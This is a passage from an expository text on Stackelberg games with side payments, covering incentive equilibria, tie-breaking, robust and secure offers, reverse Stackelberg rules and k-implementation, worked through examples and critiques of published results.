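To see why she stops at these probabilities, let q be the probability of Down. Without a payment, the follower gets 0 from Left, q from Right and 4q − 2 from Middle. The table shows the payment needed to make him play Left.

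| q | His best unpaid response | Expected payment for Left | Her payoff before paying | Her payoff after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Right | 1/3 | 0 | −1/3 |
| 1/2 | Right | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2/3 | Middle or Right | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 5/6 | Middle | 4/3 | 3/2 | 1/6 |
| 1 | Middle | 2 | 2 | 0 |

As q increases, the leader's payoff before the payment rises at a rate of 3. Up to q = 2/3, the follower's best alternative to Left is Right, and the payment rises at a rate of 1. Beyond that point, his best alternative is Middle, and the payment rises at a rate of 4, so she sets q = 2/3. Her payoff is at most 0 in the program for Middle and at most −1/3 in the program for Right, so she keeps the solution for Left.

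The leader plays Up only because Middle is then bad for the follower. Compared with always playing Down, mixing lowers her payoff before the payment from 2 to 1, but it also lowers the expected payment from 2 to 2/3.

If the leader could mix but not pay, she could not reach (Down, Left), because the follower prefers Right to Left if there is any chance she will play Down. He would play Left only if she always played Up, which would give her −1.

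If the leader could pay but had to commit to a single action, she would get 0 from Down, after paying the follower 2, and −1 from Up. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also considered a leader who promises payments but then chooses her action at the same time as the follower. To pay less than 2, she would have to play Up with some probability, because the follower still demands 2 if she plays only Down. But without a commitment, she plays Up only if it is at least as good for her as Down. Up always gives her −1, so her overall payoff would then be at most −1.

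### An efficient response but not always an efficient outcome

A leader who commits to a single action and pays does best to buy the response with the largest joint payoff. Gupta and Schewe proved that the same is true when she mixes. Suppose that in an incentive equilibrium she plays the mixture p and pays c for b, but that some other response b′ has a larger expected joint payoff against p. She could keep the mixture and offer the follower, for b′ instead of b,

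c′ = c + u_F(p, b) − u_F(p, b′),

where u_F(p, b) is his expected payoff from b before any transfer. This amount cannot be negative, because he was willing to play b for c when he could have played b′ for nothing. With c′ he gets exactly as much from b′ as he used to get from b, so he accepts. The whole increase in joint payoff then goes to the leader. That is impossible if she was already doing as well as she could, so no such b′ exists.

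The proof keeps p fixed, so it does not show that the leader picks an efficient mixture. In the game where she needs both instruments, her mixture gives a joint payoff of 1 with Left and 1/3 with Middle or Right, so Left is the efficient response to it. But if she always played Down, the joint payoff would be 2 with either Left or Middle.

The leader chooses the mixture that leaves her with the most after paying, even though it lowers the joint payoff, just as she produced more in the duopoly than was best for joint profit. Moving from Down alone to the mixture lowers the joint payoff by 1 but lowers the follower's guaranteed payoff by 4/3, and she keeps the difference of 1/3. Allowing payments therefore raises her payoff from 0 to 1/3 and lowers his from 2 to 2/3, so he loses four times as much as she gains.

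Gupta and Schewe wrote in 2015 that their approach "always gives socially optimal outcomes", but this game is a counterexample. *Buying Optimal Payoffs in Bi-Matrix Games* says only, in the corresponding passage, that the approach often leads to a good social outcome.

### Tests on random games

Gupta and Schewe's random games, 100,000 of each size, also show how much a leader who can already mix gains from payments. Solving a game took only about 22 milliseconds on average, even with ten actions on each side. The table gives the average results for payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

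| Follower's actions | Leader's actions | Leader, no payments | Leader, with payments | Average payment | Follower, no payments | Follower, with payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.031 | 0.613 | 0.621 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.786 | 0.798 | 0.020 | 0.577 | 0.586 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.866 | 0.869 | 0.010 | 0.523 | 0.529 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.929 | 0.930 | 0.003 | 0.432 | 0.434 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.711 | 0.752 | 0.043 | 0.684 | 0.698 |
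| 3 | 3 | 0.801 | 0.819 | 0.027 | 0.648 | 0.662 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.817 | 0.857 | 0.026 | 0.725 | 0.559 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.954 | 0.967 | 0.004 | 0.684 | 0.185 |

The leader gains from payments at every game size, but by at most about 0.04. When she has ten actions and the follower has two, she gains only 0.0003. With many actions of her own, she can usually find a mixture that gets her a good outcome without paying. Her gain grows when the follower has more actions, probably because her mixture then has to make more alternatives unattractive. When she has three actions, she gains 0.013 against two follower actions, 0.018 against three and 0.040 against five.

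The average payment falls steadily as the leader gets more actions. Gupta and Schewe explain that a very large game almost certainly contains a cell where both players' payoffs are close to the maximum, and the follower needs hardly any payment to choose it. They say that the payment also falls, though less clearly, as the follower gets more actions. But in their figures it rises at first, from 0.031 to 0.043, when the leader has two actions and the follower goes from two to three.

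In the games with whole-number payoffs from −10 to 10, the leader's average payoff rose from 4.23 to 4.75 in the smallest games, where she paid 0.66 on average, and from 9.42 to 9.73 in the largest, where she paid 0.07. The reported rise with five leader actions and two follower actions, from 7.67 to 8.72, is far larger than at neighbouring sizes. Converting the result for payoffs between 0 and 1 to this scale gives about 7.7, so 8.72 is probably a misprint for 7.72.

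The follower's gains are smaller still, between 0.002 and 0.014 at the first six sizes in the table. The last figure in the follower's column, 0.185, must be a mistake, as the previous section explained. The fall from 0.725 to 0.559 in the row above it is also doubtful, because the follower's average rose from 5.89 to 6.74 in the whole-number games of that size. *Equilibria in Finite Games*, a doctoral thesis (Gupta, 2015), has the same numbers, so it does not help settle the matter.

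Gupta and Schewe also compared incentive equilibria with the Nash equilibrium that was best for the leader in each game. Because Nash equilibria are slow to compute, they used only 10 games at each size. In the smallest games, the leader averaged 5.96 with payments, 4.28 by commitment alone and 1.34 in Nash equilibrium, while the follower averaged 5.24, 4.05 and 3.53. The order of the leader's averages was certain in advance, because the options with payments include those of commitment alone, which in turn include the Nash equilibria. The sizes of the differences mean little, because her average with payments was only 4.75 in the 100,000 games of the same kind. Ten games are also too few to show whether the follower, whose payoff could have moved either way, usually does better than in a Nash equilibrium.

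## What happens when the follower is indifferent

With the 30-dollar discount, Air India and Ryan Air are both worth 200 to the travel agent's customer. If he books Ryan Air, he loses nothing, but the agent gets 5 dollars instead of 70. A leader who pays only the minimum always runs this risk, because that payment leaves the follower indifferent.

When the follower is indifferent between several best responses, the strong convention assumes he picks the one that is best for the leader, while the weak convention assumes he picks the one that is worst for her. She may also be unable to predict his choice, for instance if he tosses a coin. The table shows what she earns in each case, in dollars.

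| What the customer does when indifferent | Discount of 30 | Discount of 30.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Books Air India | 70 | 69.99 |
| Tosses a coin | 37.50 | 69.99 |
| Books Ryan Air | 5 | 69.99 |

*Buying Optimal Payoffs in Bi-Matrix Games* suggests paying the follower an extra cent, which makes him strictly prefer Air India. The leader would do better to keep the cent only if the chance of his booking Ryan Air without it were below 1 in 6,500.

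Theorists give two reasons for assuming that an indifferent follower chooses the action the leader prefers. Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, call the assumption reasonable when there is only one follower, since he can help the leader without lowering his own payoff. Sauerberg and Oesterheld make the assumption to ensure that a best offer exists. If the follower broke ties against the leader, she would have to offer more than the minimum payment that makes him indifferent, and no offer would be best because a smaller extra amount would always be enough.

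### Whether the leader owes him a favour in return

Gupta and Schewe argue that a leader who relies on the follower to break ties in her favour should also break ties in his, by choosing the commitment that is best for him when several are equally good for her. They call the result a friendly incentive equilibrium. To find it, the leader first computes her highest possible payoff and then solves a second set of linear programs, which maximise the follower's payoff while keeping hers at that level.

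They support the argument with this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Under the strong convention, the leader can commit to Up and count on the follower to play Left. She gets 1, her highest possible payoff, and he gets 0. Down would also have given her 1, but it would have given him 1 instead of 0. Gupta and Schewe think a real person would be unlikely to accept this pointless harm when he could retaliate by playing Right without lowering his own payoff.

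The example doesn't settle whether the leader owes the follower anything, because Down is also her safer choice. It gives her 1 whatever he does, so a selfish leader with any doubt about his goodwill would choose it too.

In the prisoner's dilemma with −8 for mutual defection, the friendly choice is the riskier one. If the leader gives up enough payoff to get the follower to cooperate, she ends up with −2 whether she cooperates or defects herself, so under the friendly rule she cooperates. But in both cases the follower is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If he defects, she gets −10 if she cooperated and −8 if she defected. Cooperating is safer for her only if good treatment makes him sufficiently less likely to defect.

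The definition of the incentive equilibrium assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour however she treats him, so she has no selfish reason to be friendly. If he instead favours only leaders who treat him well, her choice of commitment affects how he breaks ties, and commitments that are equally good for her under the definition can give her different payoffs.

The follower's goodwill is also worth very little to the leader if she can pay. A customer who is indifferent at a 30-dollar discount and books Air India saves the agent only one cent, because a discount one cent larger would have secured the booking anyway. She can't return the favour by breaking a tie in his favour, since she has only one best offer. The argument for goodwill is stronger where the leader can't pay and depends on the follower's choice.

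### A payoff she can approach but not reach

Suppose the follower still maximises his own payoff but, when indifferent, picks the response that hurts the leader most. He would not accept a lower payoff to punish her or to hold out for more. *Buying Optimal Payoffs in Bi-Matrix Games* calls a commitment secure against him if every response other than the one she intends would either lower his payoff or leave hers at least as high. A secure incentive equilibrium is the secure commitment that gives her the highest payoff.

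Such an equilibrium may not exist, even in a game as small as this one, where the leader has a single action:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Her only action** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the leader pays nothing, the follower plays Right and she gets 0. If she promises him any amount ε > 0 for Left, he plays Left and she keeps 1 − ε. She can get 0.99 or 0.999, but never 1, so she has no best offer.

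The article also contains a proof that an exactly optimal secure solution, where there is one, never requires a payment. Suppose that the leader has such a solution and pays c > 0 for the response b. She can cancel any payments for other responses, as before. Because the solution is secure, each other response is either worse for the follower than b with its payment, or just as good for him and no worse for her. That leaves three possibilities:

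- Every other response is worse for him. She can then cut c by less than the smallest amount he would lose by switching, and he will still play b. She keeps more than before, so the solution was not optimal.
- Some other responses are just as good for him, and all of them are strictly better for her. She can then stop paying for b and ask for one of these instead. If she picks the one that gives her the least, no tie can hurt her, and she still gets more than before. So again the solution was not optimal.
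- Some other response is just as good for him and gives her exactly the same payoff. She can ask for that one and cancel the payment, which leaves her with an optimal secure solution that costs nothing.

The solution can be optimal only in the last case. So if paying gets the leader more than she could get by commitment alone, she has no exactly optimal secure offer. The travel agent is in this position, since offering 30.001 is better for her than offering 30.01. If she has to quote whole cents, her best offer is 30.01.

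Starting from any incentive equilibrium, the leader can raise the payment by a small ε. This makes the named response better for the follower than every alternative by at least ε, and lowers her own payoff by only ε. The article calls the result ε-optimal. In the prisoner's dilemma, paying 1 + ε instead of 1 prevents her payoff from dropping from −2 to −10.

The follower can lose much more from his hostility, as in this example from the article:

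| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |

With a helpful follower, the friendly solution is Up and Left, and both players get 1. If the follower is hostile, the leader can't safely play Up without paying him, because he would answer with Right. She plays Down instead, which makes him strictly prefer Left, so she still gets 1 but he gets 0. *Buying Optimal Payoffs in Bi-Matrix Games* concludes that the inconsiderate follower is the one who suffers. In this game, he suffers only because the leader won't give up even a cent. If she played Up and promised him a cent for Left, she would get 0.99 and he would get 1.01.

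### When she misjudges his payoffs

An arbitrarily small ε is enough only if the leader knows the follower's payoffs exactly. Suppose that each of her estimates may be wrong by up to δ in either direction, and write ĉ for the minimum payment she calculates from them. The action she wants may be worth δ less to him than she thinks, and his best alternative δ more. The true minimum payment can therefore be as high as

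ĉ + 2δ.

She has to add a margin of 2δ, plus a little more to break the tie, to be certain of his choice. The same margin is enough for a mixed strategy, because his expected payoffs are averages of payoffs that she has each estimated to within δ. If her errors go the other way, the true minimum may be as low as ĉ − 2δ, and she gives up 4δ more than she needed to. She needs no margin for an error that affects all his actions equally, since only the differences between his payoffs affect his choice.

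If the travel agent may be wrong by 5 dollars about each flight, she needs to offer a discount of just over 40 dollars and keeps just under 60. If she offers 39 and the customer needs 40, he books Ryan Air and she gets 5. Offering a dollar too little therefore costs her about 55 dollars, compared with the one dollar she would lose by offering a dollar more than necessary.

In general, if the follower plays b′ instead of b, her loss compared with a sufficient payment c is

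u_L(a, b) − c − u_L(a, b′).

This amount depends on how much worse b′ is for the leader, not on the size of the shortfall.

Offering a discount large enough to guarantee that the follower accepts is not always the agent's best choice. If the discount he needs is equally likely to be anything from 20 to 40 dollars, she does best to offer the full 40. If it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60 dollars, she does best to offer 47.50, which he will refuse about one time in five. She then earns 42.60 on average, compared with 40 if she offers 60.

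*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) studies the corresponding problem for a leader who can't pay the follower. The follower may choose any action whose payoff is less than s below his highest, and the leader plans for the one that is worst for her. He might depart from the best response she calculated because she has misjudged his payoffs, he has misread her probabilities, or he can't work out his best response.

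How much the leader loses depends on what Gan and colleagues call the inducibility gap, D. This is the largest number such that, for every follower action, she has some strategy that makes that action better for him than any other by at least D. With payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, they proved that she loses at most s/D compared with the strong Stackelberg equilibrium if s is smaller than D. She can keep her loss within this bound by playing her usual best strategy with probability 1 − s/D and, with probability s/D, the strategy that most favours the response she wants.

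If D is small, this bound guarantees her little. A leader who can pay has a simpler option, which Gan and colleagues do not discuss. She can take an incentive equilibrium and add s to the payment, which rules out every other response and costs her exactly s. D cannot exceed 1 on this scale, so her loss is never above their bound, and the method works even when s is larger than D. She also avoids a difficult calculation. Gan and colleagues proved that even approximating the best robust strategy without payments is NP-hard, so an efficient general method would also solve a large class of problems that have no known efficient solution.

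### Why the best mixture usually depends on a tie

A leader who optimises her probabilities creates ties for the follower, so ties are not just rare coincidences. In Conitzer's matrix, her best mixture plays each action with probability 1/2, the point at which the follower becomes indifferent between Left and Right. She gets 2.5 if he plays Right but only 0.5 if he plays Left.

Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) showed in *Pure or Unstable* that when the leader's optimal strategy is mixed, it almost always relies on the follower breaking ties in the leader's favor. They call a strong Stackelberg equilibrium unstable if the follower has another best response to the same leader strategy that gives the leader strictly less. Their main theorem is that, for any fixed follower payoffs, if the leader's payoffs are drawn from any continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader's optimal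 strategy is unique and is either pure, or mixed and unstable. If the follower's payoffs are random too, a pure optimal strategy is also stable, again with probability one.

The proof starts from the set of leader strategies to which a given response is best. The leader's payoff from that response is linear in her probabilities, so a unique optimum must lie at a corner of the set. If she mixes at that corner, she can shift her probabilities slightly in either of two opposite directions. At least one shift must leave the set, so a second response must be equally good for the follower at the corner. The leader would get the same payoff from both responses only by coincidence, which has probability zero when her payoffs are random.

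Their worked example has the same follower payoffs as Conitzer's matrix. With those payoffs, an optimum at one half is stable only if the leader's payoffs in the left column have the same sum as those in the right column. In Conitzer's matrix the sums are 1 and 5, so the condition fails. Zero-sum games are an exception to the general pattern. Their equilibria are always stable, because whenever the follower is indifferent between two responses, the leader is too.

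The theorem is about the leader's strategy, not her payoff. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) had already shown that in generic games, meaning all but exceptional ones, her payoff has a single value however the follower breaks ties. She can get as close to that value as she likes by moving slightly away from the tie, for example by playing Up with probability 0.49. Bulinski and colleagues add that if she stays too close to the tie, a follower who is willing to sacrifice a little, or who makes a small mistake, can still harm her greatly.

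They do not consider payments, but one can infer from their definition and proof that a payment slightly above the minimum restores stability. If the leader in Conitzer's matrix keeps the even mixture and promises the follower ε for playing Right, the follower strictly prefers Right and the leader gets 2.5 − ε.

The minimum payment has the opposite effect, because it creates a tie even when she plays a single action. If the argument in their proof is extended to a leader who can pay, then with probability one her best combination of strategy and payment is stable only if she plays a single action and pays nothing. This best combination is also unique, so in such games there are no alternatives to which the friendly rule could apply.

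The leader can sometimes restore stability with a smaller loss by adjusting her probabilities than by paying the follower. To make Right better than Left by a margin m in Conitzer's matrix, she can pay m or lower the probability of Up by m/2, which reduces her payoff by only m/2. In the game where she has a single action, she has no probabilities to adjust, so she has to pay. Guards who plan patrols against an attacker usually can't pay him, so they have to adjust the probabilities.

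## Rules that tie the leader's action to the follower's

A leader who promises to pay the follower for a particular response still fixes her own action, or at least its probabilities, before he chooses. She can often do better by making her action, like the payment, depend on what he does. An electricity company does this when it publishes a tariff that determines a customer's bill from how much power he decides to use.

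In a reverse Stackelberg game, the leader announces a rule that assigns one of her actions to each of the follower's. The follower chooses his action knowing the rule, and she then takes the action it assigns. In *Information Structure, Stackelberg Games, and Incentive Controllability*, Ho, Luh and Muralidharan (1981) stressed that she is the leader because she announces first, even though she acts last. Other writers call it an inverse Stackelberg game or an incentive problem, according to *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part I*, a survey by Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2012).

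The ordinary Stackelberg game is the special case in which the leader's rule is to take the same action whatever the follower does. A leader who can choose any rule therefore does at least as well as one who can only fix an action. To use a rule that depends on the follower's action, the leader has to see that action before she takes her own, and she has to be bound by the rule.

### From the ideal outcome to a rule

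In the late 1970s, several control theorists found games in which a leader with such a rule could get the best outcome in the whole game, as if the follower shared her aims. Ho and colleagues thought that the techniques looked "somewhat specialized and magical", and showed that a simple method lay behind them:

1. Find the pair of actions the leader would choose if she controlled both players.
2. Propose a rule that passes through this pair, so that if the follower does his part, the rule prescribes hers.
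3. Choose the slope of the rule so that his part is also his best response.

For example, let u be the leader's action and v the follower's, where both can be any number. Their payoffs are

leader: −(u − 1)² − (v − 2)²

follower: −v² + 2u.

The leader's ideal outcome is u = 1 and v = 2, which gives her 0. The follower prefers v = 0 and gains 2 from every unit of u. If she fixes u, he plays v = 0 whatever its value, so her best choice is u = 1, which gives her −4 and him 2.

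A straight-line rule through her ideal outcome has the form u = 1 + k(v − 2). With this rule, the follower's payoff is

−v² + 2 + 2k(v − 2),

which is largest at v = k. The leader wants v = 2, so she sets k = 2 and announces

u = 1 + 2(v − 2).

The follower plays v = 2, the rule sets u = 1, and the leader gets her ideal outcome. The slope of 2 is right because, near v = 2, each extra unit of v directly lowers the follower's payoff by 4, and the rule offsets this by raising u by two units, each worth 2 to him.

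Ho and colleagues call a game linearly incentive-controllable if some straight-line (affine) rule makes the follower choose the leader's ideal outcome. If each player controls several quantities, the rule's slope becomes a matrix. The property fails if the leader's action has no effect on the follower's payoff. If each unit of u were worth h to the follower instead of 2, the slope would have to be 4/h, which is 40 when h is 0.1. No slope works when h is 0.

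The method also applies to an electricity company with limited capacity, whose regulator caps its profit at a fixed amount per unit sold. The company therefore wants its customer to use the full capacity. It can set the price per unit so that the customer wants to buy exactly that much, and add a fixed charge that brings its profit up to the cap.

### When a straight line is enough

Zheng and Basar (1982), in *Existence and derivation of optimal affine incentive schemes for Stackelberg games*, explained geometrically why straight-line rules work so often. Take all the pairs (u, v) that the follower likes at least as much as the leader's target. In the example, his payoff at the target is −2, so these are the pairs on or above the curve

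u = v²/2 − 1.

A rule works if it touches this region only at the target, because every other point on the rule is then worse for the follower. The region is strictly convex, meaning that its edge curves outward with no straight stretches, so the tangent at the target meets the region nowhere else. At v = 2 the tangent has a slope of 2, the same slope found above.

Their proof requires the follower's payoff to be smooth and to respond to the leader's action near the target. It doesn't use the leader's payoff, so the same construction can induce outcomes that are terrible for the follower. The rule u = −100 + 2(v − 2) also makes him play v = 2, and leaves him with −204. He accepts because the model doesn't let him refuse. In contract theory, as Groot and colleagues point out, the follower can usually refuse a contract that leaves him too badly off, but the usual formulations of the reverse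 Stackelberg game have no such condition.

Zheng and Basar also considered a leader who sees only part of what the follower does. Suppose the follower divides his effort between two tasks and the leader sees only the total. Her rule can then control the total, but he will divide it as he likes, so she has to find the total and the action of her own that are best for her given his preferred division. Under similar conditions, a straight-line rule based on the total gets her that outcome, which may be worse for her than her ideal.

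Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2016) later relaxed the conditions on the follower's payoff in *Optimal affine leader functions in reverse Stackelberg games*, allowing it to have kinks and the region to bend inward in places. If u and v are single numbers and the region's edge bends inward at the target, every straight line through the target cuts into the region, so the leader needs a curved rule. If she controls several quantities, a straight line can sometimes still avoid the region. They also proved that the general problem, in which the leader must find both the target and the rule, is NP-hard.

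### Inducing by threat

In the example, the rule raises the leader's payoff from −4 to 0 and lowers the follower's from 2 to −2. An offer of payment couldn't lower the follower's payoff, because he could ignore it and keep his guaranteed payoff. The rule takes that option away, because if he plays v = 0 as before, the leader plays u = −3 and he gets −6.

An example from Groot and colleagues follows the same pattern. The players have costs instead of payoffs, (v − 5)² + u² for the leader and u² + v² − uv for the follower. If the leader can only fix her action, she does best with u = 2. The follower then plays v = 1, and the costs are 20 for her and 3 for him. The rule u = 2v − 10 lowers her cost to 0 and raises his to 25.

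The leader must also be able to keep to the rule when it hurts her. Suppose the follower in the first example defies her and plays v = 0. The rule then requires u = −3, which gives her −20, whereas u = 1 would give her −4. If he expects her to play u = 1 anyway, he will defy her. She is tempted to break the rule only after he defies her, because u = 1 is her best action once he has played v = 2. By contrast, a leader who promises a payment is tempted to break her word after the follower complies.

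Ho and colleagues wanted to avoid threats that the follower would not believe. The obvious way to control him is to threaten severe punishment unless he does what the leader wants, but they noted that carrying out the threat may hurt her too. A straight-line rule can still include a threat he would not believe, as the −20 shows.

Zheng and Basar consider straight-line rules softer than an outright threat, which is true for small deviations but not for large ones. One outright threat is "u = 1 if you play 2, and otherwise u = −1", which is just harsh enough to make the follower comply under the strong convention. If he plays 1.9 by mistake, the straight-line rule prescribes u = 0.8 and the leader gets −0.05, while the outright threat prescribes −1 and she gets about −4. If he plays 0, she gets −20 under the straight-line rule but only −8 under the outright threat. The outright threat is therefore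 easier to believe against a follower who considers ignoring her altogether.

### When the leader's action has a floor

Many actions can't be negative. A firm can't produce a negative amount, and an employer usually can't pay a negative wage. Now suppose u must be at least 0, so the leader can no longer threaten −3 or even −1.

A test from Zheng, Basar and Cruz (1984), *Stackelberg Strategies and Incentives in Multiperson Deterministic Decision Problems*, shows what she can still achieve. She can induce a target if, for every other action the follower might take, she has some response that leaves him worse off than at the target. The harshest response she has left is u = 0. Against that he would play v = 0 and get 0, so she has to give him at least 0 at the target:

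−v² + 2u ≥ 0, or u ≥ v²/2.

(If he gets exactly 0, he is indifferent, and she relies on the strong convention again or raises u slightly.)

Her ideal outcome fails the test, because v = 2 now requires u to be at least 2. To find the best outcome that passes, she puts u = v²/2 into her own payoff, which becomes

−(v²/2 − 1)² − (v − 2)².

The slope of this expression is 4 − v³, so it peaks where v³ = 4. There, v ≈ 1.59, u ≈ 1.26, and the leader's payoff is about −0.24. She asks for a lower v and gives up a higher u than she would like. The follower gets 0, compared with −2 when u had no lower limit.

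The floor also determines whether a rule can threaten the follower or only reward him. If the leader can fix only a single action, she chooses u = 1 and the follower gets 2. A rule that never goes below 1 can therefore only reward him relative to that outcome. The table compares different floors and includes an ordinary payment, which assumes the players can transfer payoff one for one.

| What the leader can do | u | v | Her payoff | His payoff |
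|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix u | 1 | 0 | −4 | 2 |
| Fix u and pay him 1 for playing v = 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Announce a rule with u ≥ 1 | 1.70 | 1.18 | −1.16 | 2 |
| Announce a rule with u ≥ 0 | 1.26 | 1.59 | −0.24 | 0 |
| Announce a rule with u ≥ −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Most of the leader's gain comes from rewards. A rule with u ≥ 1 raises her payoff by 2.84, from −4 to −1.16. If she can also threaten the follower, her payoff rises by only another 1.16, but the follower's falls by 4.

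The leader also gives up less by rewarding the follower through u than by making a transfer. With a transfer, she loses one unit of payoff for each unit he receives. When she raises u slightly above 1, she loses almost nothing, because u is still close to her preferred level, and he gains 2 for each unit of u. Even at u = 1.70, she loses only about 0.70 to give him one more unit of payoff.

The leader can reach her ideal outcome even if her action can't go below −1, so a lower floor would gain her nothing. But she can't use the straight-line rule with that floor, because the rule prescribes −3 when the follower plays 0.

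### Rules with a kink

The test for u ≥ 0 identifies the outcomes that some rule can induce, but that rule may not be a straight line. If v can be any number, every sloping line gives u < 0 for some v. Groot and colleagues concluded that, in general, if the leader's action is bounded and the follower's is not, the only straight-line rules available are constant. A constant rule is the same as fixing u, which gives the leader −4.

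If v can't be negative either, some sloping lines become possible. The best of them is the proportional rule u = 1.17v. The follower responds with v ≈ 1.17, so u is about 1.36. The leader gets −0.82 and the follower gets 1.36. Her payoff is still well below the −0.24 that is possible under the test, because a proportional rule rewards him from the first unit of v, even when v is too low to be of much use to her.

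She can fix this by paying nothing for the first units:

u = 0 up to v ≈ 0.79, and then 1.59 more for each further unit of v.

The sloping part is the tangent to the curve u = v²/2 at v ≈ 1.59. The follower gets 0 at that point, the same as from playing v = 0, so under the strong convention he plays 1.59. The leader gets the full −0.24 without a jump in the rule. Sales bonuses often have this shape, with nothing below a threshold and a steady rate above it.

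In more complicated games, the leader usually has to find such a rule by computer. *Optimal Leader Functions for the Reverse Stackelberg Game*, by Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn, describes several methods. In one, she chooses a family of curves, such as polynomials, and searches for one that passes through the target, stays within her limits and otherwise avoids the region the follower prefers. The computer can save time by checking for overlap with that region only at points on a grid, but a coarse grid can miss some overlaps. In their test with fifth-degree polynomials, a spacing of 0.1 produced rules that entered the region between grid points, so the follower would not have chosen the target. A spacing of 0.01 was fine enough. Su, Baldi and De Schutter (2016), in *Optimal nonlinear solutions for reverse Stackelberg games with incomplete information*, developed a numerical method for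 leaders who don't know everything about the follower.

### When the leader pays under the rule

The leader loses no payoff by making a threat that works, because she never has to carry it out. This is why Ho and colleagues' method lets her choose the target first and look for a rule afterwards. If she instead promises a payment, she has to make it whenever the promise works, so its cost affects which target she should choose. In April 2026, Matt, Bolognani and Dörfler noted in *Optimal Functional Incentives for Control* that the earlier control literature had generally left out this cost.

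A leader can set a payment rule once and leave it in place while conditions change. The operator of the Swiss transmission grid does something similar when it pays power plants and local networks for helping to keep the voltage steady. The payment depends on the voltage at the time, but the formula stays the same for long periods. In adaptive schemes, the leader instead revises the incentive as it sees how the follower responds.

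In the simplest version, the leader wants to keep some quantity, called the state, at a target level. In each round she loses the square of the gap between the state and the target. The follower can raise the state by an effort v, which costs him Rv². She pays him a price per unit of effort equal to a fixed rate times the gap. He is myopic, meaning that he maximises only his payoff in the current round.

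In their numerical example, the target is 1, R is 1, and in each round 40 per cent of the state carries over and the follower's effort is added to it. Without payments he does nothing, the state falls to 0 and the leader loses 1 per round. For a long horizon, their formula gives a best rate of 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67. The follower then chooses an effort of 0.83 times the gap, and the state settles at about 0.58. The leader loses 0.18 per round from the remaining gap and pays 0.24, a total of 0.42. She doesn't close the gap completely because that would increase her payments by more than it would reduce her loss from the gap.

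R does not appear in the formula. If effort cost the follower twice as much, the best rate would still be 1.67, although the state would settle at only 0.41. At any given gap, the leader would get half as much effort for the same rate, but she would also pay for only half as much. She can therefore choose the best rate without knowing R, which is useful because R is the follower's private cost and she can usually only estimate it.

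This convenience doubles what the leader pays. A myopic follower who faces a constant price per unit increases his effort until the last unit costs him as much as it earns. With a cost of Rv², his total pay is then exactly twice his total cost. In the example, he earns 0.24 for an effort that costs him 0.12. A leader who knew R could get the same effort for the minimum payment, which is half as much.

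The best rate can depend on R even over a long horizon. Matt and colleagues state without qualification in their summary that it does not, but their analysis contains an exception. If the whole state carries over from round to round instead of 40 per cent of it, the follower can close the gap permanently, and the best rate depends on how quickly it is worth doing so. With the other values unchanged, the best rate is 1 when R is 1 and 1.56 when R is 2, and it keeps rising roughly with the square root of R. They proved that over a fixed number of rounds, the best rate instead approaches a finite limit as effort becomes more and more burdensome, so the leader should not keep raising her offer to a very reluctant follower.

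The results also depend on the follower being myopic. Because the price rises with the gap, a follower who looked ahead might let the gap widen to earn more later.

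## Several followers, and players who can pay each other

A leader with one follower has to pay whenever her promise works, because the follower alone decides whether to earn the payment. With two or more followers, she can promise to pay for a combination of actions that won't occur once they have all responded to the promise. Such a promise can change what the followers do without costing her anything.

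### Promises that nobody collects

Monderer and Tennenholtz studied such promises in *K-Implementation* (2004). Their promiser is an outside party who takes no action in the game. She can't change the rules, forbid actions or fine anyone, but she sees what the players do, and they trust her to pay. She assumes only that nobody chooses a dominated action. An action is dominated if some other action is never worse for the player and sometimes better.

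The promiser has a set of outcomes she would accept. Her promises are a k-implementation of that set if players who avoid dominated actions always reach an outcome in it, and if she then never owes more than k in total.

In their example, two players each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. A player who uses a provider alone gets 6 from the fast one or 4 from the slow one. If both choose the same provider, each gets half that amount. The first player chooses the row.

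| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

Each player wants the provider the other doesn't use. Neither action is dominated, so all four outcomes are possible. In the equilibrium where both mix, each picks the fast provider with probability 0.8. They choose the same provider 68 per cent of the time and each average a payoff of only 3.6.

To keep them apart, the outside party promises the first player 10 if both choose Fast, and the second player 10 if both choose Slow:

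| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 12 |

Whatever the other player does, the first is now better off choosing Fast and the second Slow. They choose different providers, so the promiser owes nothing. Promises of 1 and 4 would have been just enough, but she saves nothing by promising less.

In this outcome, the first player gets 6 and the second gets 4. A promiser who wants a fairer result can toss a coin and privately tell each player which provider to use, so that both get 5 on average. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that she can support any correlated equilibrium in this way at no cost.

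### The price of a single outcome

Let z be the outcome the promiser wants, z_i player i's action in it, and z_−i the actions of everyone else. The lowest price of z is

k(z) = Σ_i [ max over x_i of u_i(x_i, z_−i) − u_i(z_i, z_−i) ].

Each term is the most player i could gain by abandoning z_i while the others kept to their parts, and the promiser must pay him at least that much at z. She also promises him enough to make z_i his best action when the others do something else, but she never pays this, because her promises give the others the same kind of reason to play their parts. The price is therefore zero exactly when z is a Nash equilibrium.

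In the prisoner's dilemma with −8 for mutual defection, a player gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator. The promiser can get both players to cooperate by paying each of them 1, a total of 2. She also promises slightly more than 2 to a player who cooperates alone.

The "slightly more" breaks the tie between cooperating and defecting for a player who has any doubt that the other will cooperate, but a player who is certain of it is still indifferent. A leader with one follower had to pay an extra cent to break the tie, whereas here the leader would owe the extra amount only in an outcome that won't occur.

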